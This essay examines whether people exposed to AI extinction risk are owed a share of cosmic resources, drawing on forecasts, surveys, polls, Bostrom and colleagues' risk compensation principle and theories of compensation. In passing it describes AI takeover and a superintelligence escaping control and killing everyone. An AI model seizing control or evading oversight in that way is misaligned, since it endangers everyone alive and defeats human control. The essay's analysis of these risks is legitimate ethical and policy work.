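# Extinction Risk from AI as a Ground for Living People's Claims to Cosmic Resources

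## The AI transition, its risk to everyone alive, and the resources at stake

The AI transition is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) passes from below human ability to far above it. It ends with superintelligence, which is AI that outperforms people at essentially every intellectual task. Several companies are openly trying to build it. Many researchers in the field think the transition has some chance of killing everyone alive, and this chance is called the extinction risk. If the transition goes well, it may bring enormous wealth, which could in time include cosmic resources, the matter and energy beyond Earth that a civilisation starting from Earth could reach and use.

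Very few of the people who bear this risk helped create it. Nick Bostrom, Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn have argued that those who share the risk should also share the gains. Whether they are right is mostly a philosophical question, but their argument also depends on facts about how near and how dangerous the transition is, whether anyone agreed to it, and how much there would be to share.

### How soon the transition may come

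Forecasters have recently begun to expect the AI transition much sooner. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the November forecast of the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the "AI 2027" scenario. All of its forecasters now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development by much. Such a researcher is, roughly, a system so good that a company would rather rely on it without any human researchers than employ the best human researchers in the world without any AI. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that a "top-expert-dominating AI", which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, will arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of any of them, had given only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

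They changed their minds mainly because of a report by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this amounts to a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Even in Kokotajlo's earlier model, an acceleration that large by November 2026 had less than a 4% chance.

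They then projected forward in several ways. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line puts the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher in July or September 2027, depending on how one treats uncertainty in the inputs. Fitting an exponential curve to people's own reports of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. The group's full model gives a median of February 2027 once they discard every simulated history that does not fit the 1.7-fold figure. The closeness of these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because much of it depends on METR's single estimate, and METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3-fold to threefold. The forecasters also published in a hurry and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

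Other people's forecasts vary. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a round-up of reactions to the METR report, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. The round-up also lists many sceptics.

Whether the transition comes a few years earlier or later makes little difference to the claims of living people. About 60 million of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people die each year. If the transition comes by the end of 2028, more than 98% of the people alive today will be alive when it happens, and the great majority will be even if it takes another decade.

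### How likely extinction is

The most frequently quoted estimate comes from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by AI Impacts, a research group. One question was about the chance that progress in AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The 1,321 researchers who answered this question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large answers.

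AI Impacts tried four wordings of the question. Its *FAQ* on its methods reports a median answer of 5% for three of them and 10% for the other, which the group takes as a sign that the result is robust. But the wording that drew 10% specified human inability to control AI as the cause of the disaster, and a disaster with one particular cause cannot be more probable than the same disaster from any cause. Different researchers answered the specific and general wordings, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the higher median for the specific one suggests that the answers are rough impressions.

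Some researchers object to the survey itself. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among the roughly 20,000 people AI Impacts invited. He told Scientific American for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he read the questions and declined because many of them took the existential-risk perspective for granted. Only about one in seven of those invited took part. If many others declined for the same reason, the true median among AI researchers is lower than 5%.

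There is also a newer survey than the 2023 one. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. A person could hold that policy view at almost any level of extinction risk above zero.

Individual researchers have recently given much higher estimates, though under differing conditions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects three. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50%, without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, assuming neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown. The paper keeps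 these conditions distinct, and averaging the figures would combine answers to different questions. The people who speak up are also not a random sample. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience answered a close variant of the 2023 question before the talks began. Their mean was 50.5%, about three times that of the AI researchers, but people who already worry about AI are more likely to attend such an event.

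Superforecasters, people who have repeatedly out-predicted others on questions about world events, tend to give lower estimates of the risk. In the best-known comparison, a 2022 forecasting tournament, their median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 0.4%, against about 3% for specialists. They gave those answers before most of the progress that changed the AI Futures Project's views, and superforecasters have since underestimated how fast AI would advance. They could still be right about the danger, but that error is a reason to give their low figure less weight than their record would otherwise justify.

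*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the 2023 question and got a median answer of 10%. Since language models learn from what people have written, their answers are probably better evidence about the written debate than about the risk.

The chance that everyone dies must be somewhat lower than these numbers, though nobody knows by how much. The 2023 question, and the versions of it put to the Harvard audience and the language models, combined extinction with permanent disempowerment, in which people might live on under the control of machines. A reasonable reader could put the chance that everyone dies anywhere from well under 1% to more than 10%, and some well-informed people put it far higher. Even a chance near the low end is a large risk when it falls on everyone at once. With 8.2 billion people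 alive, a 1% chance means 82 million expected deaths, and a 5% chance means 410 million.

### How far anyone has asked the public

Agreeing to a danger in advance usually changes what a person can demand afterwards, so it matters whether the people bearing the risk from AI have agreed to it. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. Tens of thousands of people have signed. The second condition treats public agreement as something companies need in addition to safety. The organisers thought this agreement was plainly absent, and the institute cited its own poll as evidence.

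The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a poll of 2,000 American adults. Only 5% wanted superhuman AI as quickly as possible, while about 64% thought that nobody should develop it until it is provably safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. The institute campaigns on this issue, and its headline figure of 64% combines people who would accept superhuman AI under certain conditions with people who would never accept it.

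A year later, pollsters without that stake in the answer found similar results. When Bryson Gillette, a communications firm, asked 1,000 registered American voters about AI "smarter than humans at nearly everything", 58% opposed companies building it and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*). In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

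People can oppose building superintelligence without wanting AI development to stop, however. When Quinnipiac offered four options on the pace of development, 30% of respondents chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% chose slowing down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* likewise found in September 2026 that Americans wanted slower development without a halt. Yet when Data for Progress described a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause advanced AI and permanently ban superintelligence, 68% of likely voters backed it and 25% opposed it, as Common Dreams reported. The answers vary with the wording of the question, but hardly anyone asks for development at full speed.

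Outside the United States, the evidence is thinner and more mixed. A poll commissioned by Politico in Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Spain and the United States found that between 45% and 51% of respondents in each country wanted AI to slow down, while between 31% and 40% wanted more powerful models for the benefits they might bring (Vesti.az, *Большинство жителей шести стран увидели в ИИ угрозу человечеству*, September 2026). *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports that Gallup found more optimism than concern about AI across 37 countries, with the concern concentrated in the West. But Gallup's respondents were judging AI in general, so their optimism doesn't show that they accept a risk of extinction.

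A poll of a thousand people is far from the agreement of 8.2 billion, and Americans, whom pollsters have questioned most closely, make up about 4% of the people at risk. No electorate appears to have voted on whether anyone should build superintelligence. Americans elected a Congress in November 2026, but voters choosing between candidates who differ on dozens of subjects can't easily accept or refuse one particular risk. It would be too strong to conclude that humanity has refused it, since a real minority in every one of these polls wants AI sooner, perhaps because they are ill and hope for a cure. It is safer to conclude that almost nobody has had the chance to accept or refuse the risk.

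### How much there is to share

Because the expansion of the universe is speeding up, a spacecraft leaving today could never reach galaxies beyond a certain distance. The number of stars within reach is therefore finite, and it depends on how fast the spacecraft can go. *Eternity in Six Hours* (Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, 2013) calculates that self-copying probes could reach about 116 million galaxies at half the speed of light and about 4 billion at 99% of it. With some 50 billion stars to a galaxy, this comes to roughly 6 × 10^18 stars at the lower speed and 2 × 10^20 at the higher, or 10^18 to 10^20 when rounded down.

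Dividing this equally among everyone now alive is simple:

- At the low end, 10^18 stars ÷ 8.2 × 10^9 people ≈ 1.2 × 10^8, or about 120 million stars each.
- At the high end, 10^20 stars ÷ 8.2 × 10^9 people ≈ 1.2 × 10^10, or about 12 billion stars each.

So an equal share is at least 100 million stars. For comparison, the Milky Way has 100 billion to 400 billion, and the Sun alone gives off around 20 trillion times as much power as humanity uses.

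The calculation assumes that no other civilisation has got there first, and that humanity or its machines will build craft that can cross between galaxies. The nearest large galaxy is 2.5 million light years away, so most of any share would be out of reach for at least millions of years, and its owner could benefit from that part only by living that long or trading it for something closer. The divisor is also open to dispute, because 8.2 billion leaves out everyone born later, who might easily outnumber the living many times over. A special claim for the living would have to justify excluding them.

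No one owns any of these stars. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, no state may appropriate outer space or any celestial body by claiming sovereignty, by using or occupying it, or by any other means. States must explore and use space for the benefit of all countries, but the treaty contains no formula for dividing what they find there.

Nobody owns cosmic resources, and there is no agreed rule for dividing them, so people could claim a share on many grounds, such as being human, needing the resources, reaching them first, or having built the machines that made the journey possible. Living people can also point to the risk to their lives from the AI transition that brought those resources within reach. Does having borne that risk give them a special claim to the resources?

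## The argument that shared risk earns a share of the future

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, argue that people who bear the risk of the AI transition should get some of the benefits. They wrote a first version in 2016 and published the paper in 2020 in an Oxford University Press book on the ethics of AI. The argument about risk takes up two paragraphs, and most of the paper is about other problems that superintelligence would create for governments, such as races between developers and the treatment of digital minds.

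### The girl in Azerbaijan

Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. If a company thousands of miles away builds a superintelligence and loses control of it, she may die along with the people who built it. Economists call a cost that an activity imposes on outsiders an externality, and Bostrom and colleagues call the danger to her a risk externality, since she takes no part in the activity and has not agreed to it. Because she shares the risk, they think it is only fair that she receive "some commensurate portion of the benefits" if the outcome is good.

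They then generalise this into a Risk Compensation Principle, which applies to any risky activity, whether or not it involves AI. Under this principle, policymakers should consider arranging payment for people put at risk by someone else's activity. The payment is for the chance of harm, so it does not depend on whether the harm happens.

People usually pay for harm only after it happens. If a careless driver breaks a pedestrian's leg, the driver or an insurer pays, but if the car just misses, the pedestrian usually gets nothing. That works fairly well as long as the victim survives to collect and the driver has money or insurance. Bostrom and colleagues think payment for the risk itself matters most where one of these conditions fails. Both would fail in an extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or to collect. Anyone who wants to pay the girl has to pay her before the danger, or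 after it has passed without hurting her.

Under the principle, policymakers need only "consider" such payments, and a footnote warns against discouraging useful risk-taking. For AI, Bostrom and colleagues turn the principle into a goal called "universal benefit", under which everyone alive at the transition gets some share of the benefit as compensation for the risk. The goal also covers anyone else the transition could harm, so the claim is not limited to people alive now.

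### The steps from risk to cosmic resources

To get from the girl's example to a claim on the stars takes several more steps than two paragraphs can hold. Set out in full, the argument runs like this:

1. The AI transition exposes everyone alive to a serious risk of death.
2. Most of these people did not agree to the risk and cannot avoid it.
3. People in this position have a claim to something, even if no harm follows.
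4. The size of their claim grows with the risk and with the gains of the venture that created it.
5. The gains of the AI transition include cosmic resources.
6. So living people have a claim to large shares of cosmic resources.

Bostrom and colleagues accept something close to premises 1, 2, 3 and 5. They accept premise 4 only in part, and they never draw the conclusion.

Premise 1 rested on a modest assumption, that the risk of destruction by AI would plausibly not be very small. Surveys and forecasts since then support at least that much, though their estimates differ. But the premise does depend on the size of the risk. If the chance of extinction were one in a billion, the girl would face more danger from crossing the road, and it would be hard to see why anyone should owe her part of a galaxy.

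Premise 2 concerns both agreement and avoidance. The polls suggest that almost nobody has had a chance to agree to the risk or refuse it. People who live beside a chemical plant can at least in principle move away, and people who dislike flying can take the train, but there is nowhere on Earth to escape a superintelligence that kills everyone. The premise says "most" because some people did choose the risk. Those who work for the AI companies or invest in them knew, or could have known, what they were helping to build. If the whole claim depends on not having agreed, theirs is weaker than the girl's, and a division based on this argument might give them less.

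The best support for premise 3 comes from the gap that the Risk Compensation Principle is meant to fill. If people owed something only when they caused actual harm, a company that gambled with everyone's life would never have to pay for the gamble, because either everyone would die and nobody would be left to compensate, or everyone would survive and there would be no harm to compensate. The company would owe less than a driver who dents a parked car. That seems wrong, but it does not quite establish that the girl should get the money, since a fine paid to the state, or a prohibition, would fill the same gap. Premise 3 also requires that the exposure wronged her or left her worse off, and it is disputable whether a danger that never came about can do that.

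Premise 5 raises the question of how much of the cosmic resources comes from the AI transition. Bostrom and colleagues expect superintelligence to speed up research until technology is close to the limits of what is physically possible, which would include self-copying spacecraft able to settle other galaxies. They take the number of reachable stars from Armstrong and Sandberg, and estimate that those stars could support roughly 10^35 human lives over the rest of the universe's lifespan.

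A sceptic could reply that human engineers might have reached those stars eventually without superintelligence, in which case the transition brings the stars sooner and adds very few to the total. This is a fair point about humanity as a whole, but it matters much less for people alive now, who would die long before a slower civilisation got near another galaxy. Bostrom and colleagues think superintelligence might soon be followed by medicine that frees people from ageing. If so, the transition could be the only way for anyone alive now to own anything outside the solar system.

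### From some share to a large share

Bostrom and colleagues never say how much the girl should get, and their method can't determine it. They call it a "vector field" approach, after the mathematical object that assigns an arrow to every point in a space. The points are the many political and moral views that people already hold, and the arrows are the directions in which the special circumstances of superintelligence should push those views. Bostrom and colleagues don't try to show that any of the views is correct.

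Someone who already cares about fairness should therefore want people exposed to the risk to share in the benefits, and want this more than if there were no such risk. But the argument gives anyone indifferent to fairness no reason to pay the girl anything. It also supports more sharing without establishing how much. The paper calls for "a reasonable degree" of compensation or benefit-sharing, which a modest pension might satisfy.

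The word "commensurate" seems to imply more, but it can be read in two ways. On the first reading, the compensation matches the size of the risk. If *p* is the girl's chance of dying and *L* is the value of what she would lose, her claim is roughly *p* × *L*, which doesn't include the gains from the venture. On the second, her share of the benefits matches her share of the danger. Everyone alive has about the same chance of dying, so she would get an equal share of whatever the transition yields. Even at the low end, that is the 120 million stars worked out earlier, enough for some 10^25 human lives by the paper's estimate.

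An ordinary case shows how these readings differ. Suppose a mining company blasts a hillside above a village, which gives every villager a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying in a landslide. The hill holds, and inside it the company finds either a little copper or the richest diamond deposit in the world. If the company owes the villagers payment for the risk, it owes them the same amount whichever it finds, because the risk was the same. But if it owes them a share of what it gained by risking their lives, it owes them more if it finds diamonds.

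Premise 4 supports the villagers who want a share of the diamonds. The argument for it is that people who have something at stake in a venture normally share in its gains, as investors do, and a life is a larger stake than money. Unlike an investor's money, though, the girl's exposure to the risk did not help the venture succeed. Bostrom and colleagues offer no separate defence of this premise. Their Risk Compensation Principle, which concerns compensating people for probabilistic harm, fits the first reading better than the second.

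The conclusion also requires a stronger version of Premise 4, in which the girl's claim grows roughly in proportion to the gains. A claim that merely grows with the gains could still stay small. If each tenfold increase in the gains added the same fixed sum to what she could demand, a venture a billion times as profitable would add only nine such sums.

If it does, the proportion can be tiny. Each person would still get about 120 stars if everyone alive together had an equally divided claim to only a millionth of 10^18 stars, and the rest went to future generations, the builders or nobody. A person could reasonably call that share both large, because it is vastly more than anyone has ever owned, and trivial, because it leaves almost everything for other uses. So the disagreement over premise 4 is mostly about whether the gains should count at all, and less about the percentage.

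### Other reasons for sharing

Many people think everyone should have a share of the wealth from AI for reasons other than the risk, such as equality, need or a bargain. One way to tell whether a claim depends on the risk is to imagine that the transition is perfectly safe, since a claim based on the danger would then disappear and the others would survive.

Bostrom and colleagues give two reasons that still hold. Nobody yet knows who will build superintelligence or where, and most people would prefer a guaranteed comfortable income to a small chance of an enormous one. Almost everyone would therefore benefit from agreeing now, as with insurance, that the winners will share some of the gains. The girl would be paid because she was a party to that agreement.

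Their second reason is that generosity would become very cheap. If the world economy grew 50- to 75-fold, to about $6 quadrillion a year, 5% of it would give every person on Earth an annual income of $40,000. They argue that it would then matter more that the rich gave something than how generous they were. The girl would be well provided for, but as a gift or as relief from poverty. Her income would also be worth far less than a galaxy, and the percentage needed to fund it would fall as the economy grew, whereas a proportional claim based on risk would grow with the economy.

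*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) instead proposes that one or more corporations develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do more or less any intellectual task a person can, within a framework set by governments. People all over the world would be encouraged to buy shares in these corporations. Shareholders would profit in proportion to the gains, in line with premise 4, but they would do so because they had bought shares, and the girl's family may have nothing to invest. Wide shareholding alone would not pay a risk-based claim, though the scheme could do so if somebody gave her shares in recognition of the danger.

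The most detailed recent proposals are in *AI 2040*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues published in July 2026 to describe what they think governments should do. In it, the United States and China act together to delay superintelligence until 2040. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote a little of the scenario, summarises its economic side in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). As AI systems become able to do most white-collar jobs, American voters respond with a "citizen's dividend", a regular payment to everyone. The dividend is tied to the supply of computing power, so it rises from $25,000 per person per year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035.

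The dividend is meant to meet people's needs. They would lose their wages and still have to eat even if the AI systems were harmless. Within two years, the payment far exceeds what need could justify, and its size then reflects how much there is to hand out. It grows with the gains, like the claim in premise 4, but nobody in the story receives it for having been in danger.

In the scenario, countries other than the United States and China are offered data centres, access to the AI systems and a share of future AI wealth in return for following the rules. This is a rather one-sided bargain. Alexander remarks that the offer isn't strictly necessary, since no other country can do much with AI, and calls it "a nice gesture". But if the argument from risk is right, paying the girl would settle a debt. Her claim can't depend on whether her government signs, because she faces the same chance of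 death either way. Nor would it be enough to give the money to the government of Azerbaijan and hope that some of it reached her village.

The scenario discusses space in its epilogue and in a supplement on space governance. According to Alexander, the team moved this material out of the main text because they worried that galaxy auctions would put off policymakers in Washington. In the epilogue, people receive claims to cosmic resources and may sell them for assets on Earth, so some buy up other people's galaxies and present-day wealth carries over into space. The supplement also considers making people wait before they can sell, releasing a tenth of the resources now, a tenth in a century and a tenth in a millennium, and reserving a tenth for people who behaved altruistically. In an online discussion of the scenario, one of its writers at the AI Futures Project said these sketches were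 meant to show what concrete answers might look like, and that in practice people should mostly leave such questions to AI.

Handing out claims widely is close to what the argument from risk would recommend, because an extinction risk threatens everyone about equally. But Kokotajlo and colleagues give a different reason. They warn that if people expect bargaining power to settle who gets what, they will spend the most dangerous years competing for position when they should be cooperating to reduce the risk. This is a reason to promise shares to make the transition safer, and it would apply even if nobody had a right to anything. The tenth for altruists rewards good conduct, so it might well go to people who worked to reduce the danger. The girl in Azerbaijan has only been exposed to the danger and would have no special claim on that part.

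Some people doubt that any such share would be worth having. The essay *on owning galaxies* ridicules the expectation that shares in OpenAI will buy moons and galaxies, arguing that property rights are unlikely to outlast the arrival of superintelligence. Distance makes the problem worse, because if somebody seized the girl's stars in another galaxy, her neighbours there might not hear of it for millions of years. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) considers a suggestion from the *AI 2040* supplement that every spacecraft sent to settle another star should carry a superintelligent guard to stop the settlers from taking what belongs to others. A reliable guard would protect a share granted for any reason, but somebody would first have to decide who owned which stars.

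Another objection to the epilogue concerns equality. Bodies and minds need energy to run, so someone with a thousand galaxies might live about a thousand times as long as someone with one. If the rich may buy the claims of the poor, the distribution of wealth in the decade when superintelligence arrives will determine how long people live for the rest of time. Post-Soviet Russia is a discouraging precedent. Ordinary people received shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few owners had gained control.

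Two remedies are to ban all sales of cosmic shares, and to allocate only the nearest 1,000 light years at first, a region well inside the Milky Way, leaving everything beyond it for later rounds. Both make sense if the aim is equality, and the second leaves room for people not yet born, but neither follows from the argument about risk. People born after the transition never faced its danger, so shared risk alone gives them no claim to the later rounds. And if the girl's stars are compensation for a danger she has already been through, she is entitled to sell them, provided that nobody cheats her over the price.

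## Compensation, hazard pay and a share of the gains

People who think somebody should pay the girl in Azerbaijan for the risk to her life could mean any of three debts. Compensation would make up for something she lost. Hazard pay would be a price agreed in advance for facing a danger. A share of the gains would be her portion of what a venture earned while her life was at stake. These debts arise from different facts, so a good argument for one may not support the others.

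| | What creates the debt | Who owes it | What sets its size | Does it need consent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation | A loss, or an exposure that counts as one | Whoever caused it | The size of the loss | No, and it often arises because consent was missing |
| Hazard pay | An agreement to face a danger | Whoever made the agreement, usually an employer | Bargaining | Yes |
| A share of the gains | Having something at stake in a venture that pays off | Whoever holds the gains | What the venture yields | No, though most people with such shares agreed to them |

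### Making up for a loss

The usual definition of full compensation comes from Nozick's *Anarchy, State and Utopia* (1974). A payment fully compensates someone for another person's act if it leaves her no worse off than she would have been had the act never happened. In economic terms, it must put her on an indifference curve (a set of situations she ranks as equally good) at least as high as the one she would have been on. If a neighbour cuts down a tree that crushes her fence, and $400 would leave her no worse off, he owes her $400.

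In *Theories of compensation* (1995), Goodin uses a US Supreme Court phrase to describe compensation as "a full and perfect equivalent" for the thing lost. Anything more is overcompensation, so it would be strange to call a galaxy compensation unless the girl's loss was worth that much.

Working out the equivalent means comparing her life with one that never happened. Nozick says that he "shamelessly" ignores the general problems with this, and he leaves open whether compensation should return a person whose prospects were already improving to where she was or bring her to where she was heading. Roberts (2006), in *The Counterfactual Conception of Compensation*, argues that philosophers should drop such comparisons, because nobody has offered a positive argument for them and they can make compensation impossible or absurd. The comparison is harder than usual here, because nobody knows how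 the girl's life would have gone without an AI transition.

Goodin also distinguishes two ways of making someone as well off as before. An artificial leg gives a person who has lost a leg another means to the same ends. A Mediterranean cruise offers someone in mourning a different pleasure instead. He thinks only the first kind of compensation can make an otherwise wrongful policy legitimate, because the second forces people to swap their own goals for others, even if the new ones are equally good. He concludes that when something irreplaceable is at stake, prevention is better than compensation. If the girl survives the transition, nobody can give her back the years in which her life was in danger. Stars would be compensation of the second kind, so although she might welcome them, on Goodin's view they couldn't make it right to have risked her life.

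In *Compensation as Moral Repair and as Moral Justification for Risks*, Hayenhjelm finds two ideas in Nozick's standard. The "no worse off" reading requires that the victim's life go as well as it would have otherwise. On the "would not mind" reading, her indifference stands in for consent. If she values a risky life with a payment as much as a safe life, she wouldn't mind the risky one, so others may impose it on her.

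Both readings have problems. Under the "no worse off" reading, a person who suffers a serious wrong but still comes out ahead overall is owed nothing. This reading would also shortchange poor victims. A girl in a poor village who lacks food or schooling gains so much from a little money that a company could do terrible things to her and still leave her better off.

Hayenhjelm argues that the "would not mind" reading fails because preferring something isn't the same as permitting it. A voter who has read only one candidate's programme may prefer that candidate, but officials can't fill in her ballot on that basis, since she is entitled to decide when she knows enough to choose. Goodin similarly argues that someone who sells a house behind the owner's back, even for an excellent price, can't defend the sale by saying the owner would have agreed. So even if a perfect survey showed that most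 people would accept a 5% risk of extinction in return for a galaxy, that wouldn't mean they had accepted it.

Hayenhjelm then distinguishes payments that express regret from those that don't. She describes a university dining club whose members wrecked restaurants year after year and paid generously for the damage, and a child who breaks an antique gramophone and offers its owner a whole collection of seashells. The club's money covers the damage and the child's seashells fall far short, but only the child is expressing regret. In her view, a payment can put right a wrong only if it expresses regret, which includes an intention not to do the same again. Nobody can sincerely regret something they still plan to do, so a payment offered beforehand can't justify imposing a risk. At worst, it becomes what Peter Railton, in a criticism of Nozick, called a price for pursuing one's own ends.

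This helps the girl in one respect. Hayenhjelm counts exposing people to a risk as a possible wrong separate from any injury that follows, and thinks those responsible could make amends afterwards even to people who came to no harm. But regret doesn't determine how much they should pay. She suggests that generosity, effort and an understanding of the victim's perspective all make a payment more convincing, and she finds something disturbing about people who commit a wrong and then help themselves to great privileges. That is a reason for AI developers to give up some of their gains, but a much weaker reason for the girl to receive a payment in proportion to those gains.

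### The price of a danger

Suppose two warehouses offer the same work at the same wage, but one stores explosives, and one extra worker in every 10,000 dies there each year. Workers who know this will prefer the safe warehouse, so the owner of the dangerous one has to raise wages until enough people come, or spend money on safety if that is cheaper. Suppose the owner has to pay each worker another $1,000 a year. Some workers would have come for an extra $300, and the owner might have paid up to $3,000, so the premium depends partly on what each side could get elsewhere and doesn't exactly measure anyone's loss.

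If workers don't know about a danger, or have no other job to go to, employers don't have to pay them more for facing it. Likewise, nobody had to offer the girl in Azerbaijan anything, because she had no way to say no.

Nozick argues that such a person misses out on a share of the gains. Suppose a company would pay up to $1,000 for permission to expose a villager to some risk, and she would accept no less than $100. Any price in between leaves both better off. If the company may go ahead without asking as long as it pays full compensation, she gets $100 and the company keeps the other $900. Nozick thinks this division is unfair and arbitrary, since nobody has shown why one side should get all the gains. He calls the price the two would have agreed on beforehand "market compensation", and it is usually higher than full compensation.

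This is the closest thing to hazard pay that someone who never agreed can claim. But Nozick also says that the best way to find the price is to negotiate it, and that any other method would be very inaccurate. Fear is part of the difficulty. A man who hears that a stranger broke an arm and collected $2,000 may think the stranger did rather well. If somebody tells him that they may break his own arm next month and will pay him the same amount, he will spend the month afraid. Compensation that seems like enough afterwards may be much less than he would have demanded in advance.

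There may be no sum that everyone would accept in exchange for a risk of extinction. Soares argues in *Apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on AI* that AI developers who gamble with everyone's lives should have to pay people in advance. One reader replied that he would accept a 16% chance of death for $1 million, but that if he already had $50 million he would refuse any sum. Developers would have to satisfy everyone, so a single rich person who felt that way could block the project. Soares told critics that his claim was that risking what belongs to others without being able to cover the loss is "an indirect form of probabilistic theft", and that he hadn't meant to propose a finished policy.

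Even a price that both sides accept may not be enough to justify the risk. Robert Hughes, in *Paying People to Risk Life or Limb*, argues that a worker's consent and extra pay don't always make it right to hire her for a dangerous job, because the content of the job matters too. It seems fine to pay people to risk their lives putting out fires, but much less fine to pay them the same premium to juggle chainsaws at a billionaire's party. If this is right, AI developers would still have to show that what they were building was worth the danger, even if a worldwide vote accepted payment for the risk of extinction.

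### A claim on the winnings

Suppose a financial manager takes $10,000 from a client's savings without asking and bets it, with a 50% chance of turning it into $100,000 and a 50% chance of losing it all. He wins and quietly puts the $10,000 back. How much more does he owe the client?

- Judged after the win, compensation comes to nothing, or perhaps a little interest. She has her money and is no worse off.
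- If she had agreed in advance, with payment only if the bet won, she would have needed at least $20,000 back to break even on average. So her price starts at $10,000 on top of her savings, and the manager could have offered as much as $90,000.
- A share of the gains could be the whole $90,000, or some fraction of it if the manager deserves something for his skill.

Most people would think it outrageous for him to keep everything. She would have borne the loss if the bet had failed, and it seems unfair for one person to bear the risk while another keeps the gains. The money was also hers to begin with, so the winnings seem to belong to her.

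Something like this happened after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had used customers' money to cover shortfalls at his trading firm. FTX had invested $500 million in Anthropic in 2021, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute, and the administrators later sold the stake for more than $880 million. But they valued customers' claims in dollars at the prices of 11 November 2022, the day FTX filed for bankruptcy (Fortune, 2025). The token SOL traded at $16 that day. By April 2024, when the administrators were selling large amounts of it, it was worth about eleven times as much, according to Fortune's *FTX just sold nearly 2 billion of SOL at a steep discount* (2024). Sunil Kavuri, one of the victims, told the court that the assets belonged to the customers and that the gains should go to them.

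Customers therefore got compensation for what they had lost, but no share of the later gains. *Fallen crypto king Sam Bankman-Fried sentenced to 25 years in prison* (Australian Financial Review, 2024) reported that the judge, Lewis Kaplan, rejected the defence's argument that there had been no real loss. He said that a thief who bets stolen money in Las Vegas and wins doesn't earn a shorter sentence by paying it back. But he was talking about punishment, not about who should have the winnings. FTX is also a messier case than the manager's bet, because the exchange collapsed owing customers $8 billion, and valuing every claim as of a single date is a simple way to divide limited funds among many people.

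The girl in Azerbaijan, like the saver, would have suffered if the gamble had failed, so she has one of the saver's two reasons for claiming a share of the gains. But the manager needed the saver's money to place his bet, whereas the girl contributes nothing to an AI company's success. On this view, she is a bystander who can claim compensation for damage but not a share of the profits.

Nozick rejects a similar distinction, on which people who use a thing in production should pay its market price, while people who only damage it as a side effect need only make up the loss. He answers that places to dump side effects are also valuable and have their own prices. A factory needs somewhere to put its waste just as it needs coal. In the same way, a company that can't build superintelligence safely needs people to bear the risk, and it has made the girl bear it without paying her.

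This is a good reply, but it doesn't by itself give the girl a share of the gains. The owner of a landfill site charges the factory rent and has no automatic right to a percentage of its profits. Nozick's argument entitles the girl to whatever she could have charged for bearing the risk, which would include a percentage only if she could have bargained for one.

### A firefighter, a conscript and a family downwind

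A firefighter who gets hazard pay knew the risks, agreed to a wage and could have taken another job. Her employer or its insurer owes her compensation if she gets hurt. But she has no claim to a share of a $50 million painting she carries out of a burning house, because her wage already paid her for the danger. People who work at AI companies are in much the same position, except that many of them also bargained for shares in the company.

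A conscript faces danger without having agreed to it, and the army sets his pay. One could estimate his missing hazard pay as the difference between that pay and what the army would have had to offer to fill its ranks with volunteers. But it isn't obvious that he can claim the difference. Goodin points out that a state may do some things to people without compensating them, such as quarantining smallpox patients, closing unsafe factories and raising taxes. If a war is just and the draft is fair, conscription may belong on the same list, so that the state owes the conscript care for his wounds but nothing extra for the risk. He shares in the gains from victory as every other citizen does.

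That reasoning could weaken the girl's claim if governments representing her had decided, by a fair procedure, to take the risk for everyone's sake. It doesn't weaken her claim if private companies impose the risk, because they have no authority to draft anyone.

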